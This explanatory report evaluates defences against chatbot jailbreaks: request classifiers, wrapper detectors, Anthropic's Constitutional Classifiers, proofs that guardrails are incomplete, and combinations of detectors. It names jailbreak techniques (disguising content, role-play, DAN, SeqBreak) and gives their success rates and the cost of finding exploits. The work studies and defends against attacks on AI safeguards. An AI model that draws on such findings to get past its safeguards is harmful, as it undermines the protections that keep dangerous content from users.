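The judges take some account of wrappers, since one of their categories covers explicit attempts to remove the chatbot's rules. They also look for signs of a protective purpose, so they pass a request to explain how to identify phishing emails but flag a request to explain how phishing works, even if it comes from a curious student. Because the harmless prompts came from people using public services, the study provides little evidence of how the judges treat novelists.

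Le and colleagues have deployed the Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite judge for public chatbots. The 1.5-second wait for every prompt is evidently acceptable there, but it might not be for a voice assistant.

### Training request classifiers on wrapped prompts

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are request classifiers that learn from wrapped examples. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the content that is and isn't allowed. Anthropic used Claude to write prompts and answers in every category, then translated them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. It used this data to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The description implies that allowed prompts went through the same rewriting. If so, the training data included wrapped benign prompts, and training on such prompts nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals in the WildJailbreak experiment.

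In early 2025, Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals on ordinary traffic also rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Human attackers eventually got through in a public challenge that Anthropic ran with eight forbidden questions. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four people obtained answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Successful attackers mostly disguised the content or placed it in role-play.

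The 2025 system judged prompts and answers separately, so it could miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. Anthropic replaced its two classifiers with one that reads both the prompt and the answer. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks by human testers but increased computing costs by 50%.

To reduce computation, Anthropic runs the activation probe described earlier first and sends only suspicious exchanges to this classifier. The second stage combines the probe's score with the classifier's because Anthropic found that the two catch different attacks. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation required. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

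Disguising the content can also make the answers less useful. Some of the jailbreaks that worked on the earlier system lowered the model's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered it less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find better ones.

These results come from Anthropic's own tests and mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI, an outside tester, also used its toolkit on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, but Fable 5 has several layers of safeguards, so the classifiers may not be the only reason.

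### The safety margin

When content is ambiguous, as in cybersecurity, a request classifier can block legitimate work. Fable 5 has a large safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic therefore blocks a large share of the cybersecurity work it considers low-risk, such as scanning public systems or testing encryption protocols, though it would prefer to allow many of these uses. It also aims to block professional penetration testing until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

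A wrapper could help with ambiguous requests because it is evidence about the person asking. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same borderline security question and 20 of them mean harm. Ten of those 20 use a jailbreak wrapper, as do ten of the other 980. A classifier given only the question has to block all 1,000 or none. If it also considered the wrapper, a company could single out 20 prompts, half of them malicious, and perhaps allow the rest with a smaller safety margin. This would not catch the ten attackers who asked without a wrapper, and it would work only if innocent users rarely used such wrappers for security questions.

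### A proof that no set of guardrails is complete

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails, whether they judge the wrapper or the request. His proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy* has since published the proof, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

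The proof imagines a checker, *C*, that can confirm a statement if someone supplies a valid proof of it. For a forbidden prompt *x*, take the statement

*T*(*x*): every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.

There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so *T*(*x*) must be true for infinitely many of those prompts. Suppose a program searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until *C* confirms *T*(*x*) for one of them, then outputs that *x*. It needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about log₂ *n* more to store *n*. If the instructions take 1,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program is about 1,020 bits long. If it ever finished, this 1,020-bit program would output a prompt that *C* had confirmed requires more than a million bits, which is a contradiction. *C* can therefore never confirm *T*(*x*)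 for any forbidden prompt.

This proves less than Vassilev concludes. The statement that *C* can't confirm is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length to recognise a harmful request. A filter that blocked everything would have no gaps, though it would be useless. The claim that some prompt always gets through relies on Vassilev's informal argument that language offers limitless ways to hide an intention from a finite set of rules. This argument is plausible, and the history of jailbreaks supports it.

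*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related limit for guardrails that check programs before an AI agent runs them. When the danger depends on what a program does, no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. No finite blacklist can block every dangerous program either. A store of wrapper signatures is a similar blacklist, but for prompts instead of programs.

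These proofs don't establish how many prompts get through, how often users would send one or how much it costs to find one. Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding such prompts. He recommends searching constantly for new adversarial prompts and updating the guardrails to block them. According to Help Net Security, his goal is for the cost of finding new exploits to exceed attackers' resources. That cost already ranges from the $58 that FAR.AI needed for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for the best-defended models. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 1,700 hours, which would cost $85,000 at $50 an hour.

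### Combining the two

A service could block a prompt if either detector flags it, or only if both do. The BELLS-O rates give a rough idea of what to expect on wrapped prompts. This table combines Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 on the assumption that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Wrapped harmful prompts blocked | Wrapped harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard alone | 95.3% | 81.9% |
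| GPT-5.2 alone | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Either flags the prompt | 99.6% | 84.8% |
| Both flag the prompt | 86.2% | 13.0% |

Neither combination is clearly better than GPT-5.2 alone. Blocking a prompt when either detector flags it stops nearly every jailbreak, but also most harmless users of wrappers. Requiring both to flag it spares a few more harmless users but misses more jailbreaks. Requiring both would also let through most plain harmful requests if the wrapper detector behaved like LLM Guard.

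The wrapper detector is more useful for deciding which prompts need a closer look. Checking a million prompts with GPT-5.2 would cost about $1,050 at the BELLS-O rate and delay every user by more than a second. If cheaper detectors forwarded only 2% of prompts, GPT-5.2 would cost about $21 and the other 98% of users would hardly notice a delay. A small request classifier would also have to screen all the traffic, because plain harmful requests have no wrapper to detect. Qwen3Guard could do this in batches for about $4 per million prompts. However, GPT-5.2 would not check any jailbreak that both cheaper detectors missed.

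There is some evidence that combining defences works. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, including prompt filters, answer filters and methods that modify the prompt. It found no single best defence, but well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss in answer quality. The study grouped defences by where they act, so it does not isolate the benefit of judging both wrapper and request. It also measured quality on ordinary instructions, which would not reveal whether a combination blocks wrapped benign prompts.

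Their results also suggest that a detector should concentrate on wrappers like SeqBreak, a template that disguises the request, rather than on well-known role-play templates. Luo and Han gave each type of attack a fixed number of tries per request and counted a request as answered if any try succeeded. With five tries, three role-play templates, including DAN, succeeded on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, while asking plainly succeeded on 7% and 5%, respectively. These templates seem to make newer models more likely to refuse, so storing their signatures adds little protection for those models. With 36 tries, SeqBreak succeeded on 98% and 60% of requests, compared with 8% and 6% for asking plainly.

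Adding more detectors of the same kind helps less. Le and colleagues took a weighted average of the scores from up to four of their judges. The best single judge had an F1 score of 0.880, the best pair 0.896, the best three 0.901 and the best four 0.899. Only two of the ten groups of three improved on their best pair. All the judges followed the same instructions, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

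A wrapper detector and a request classifier should tend to make different mistakes, since they look for different things. But none of these studies compares one of each, separately and together, on harmful and harmless requests with and without wrappers. Waibl and colleagues have released their prompts to researchers on request, so someone could run both kinds of detector on all of them and count the prompts that both get wrong.
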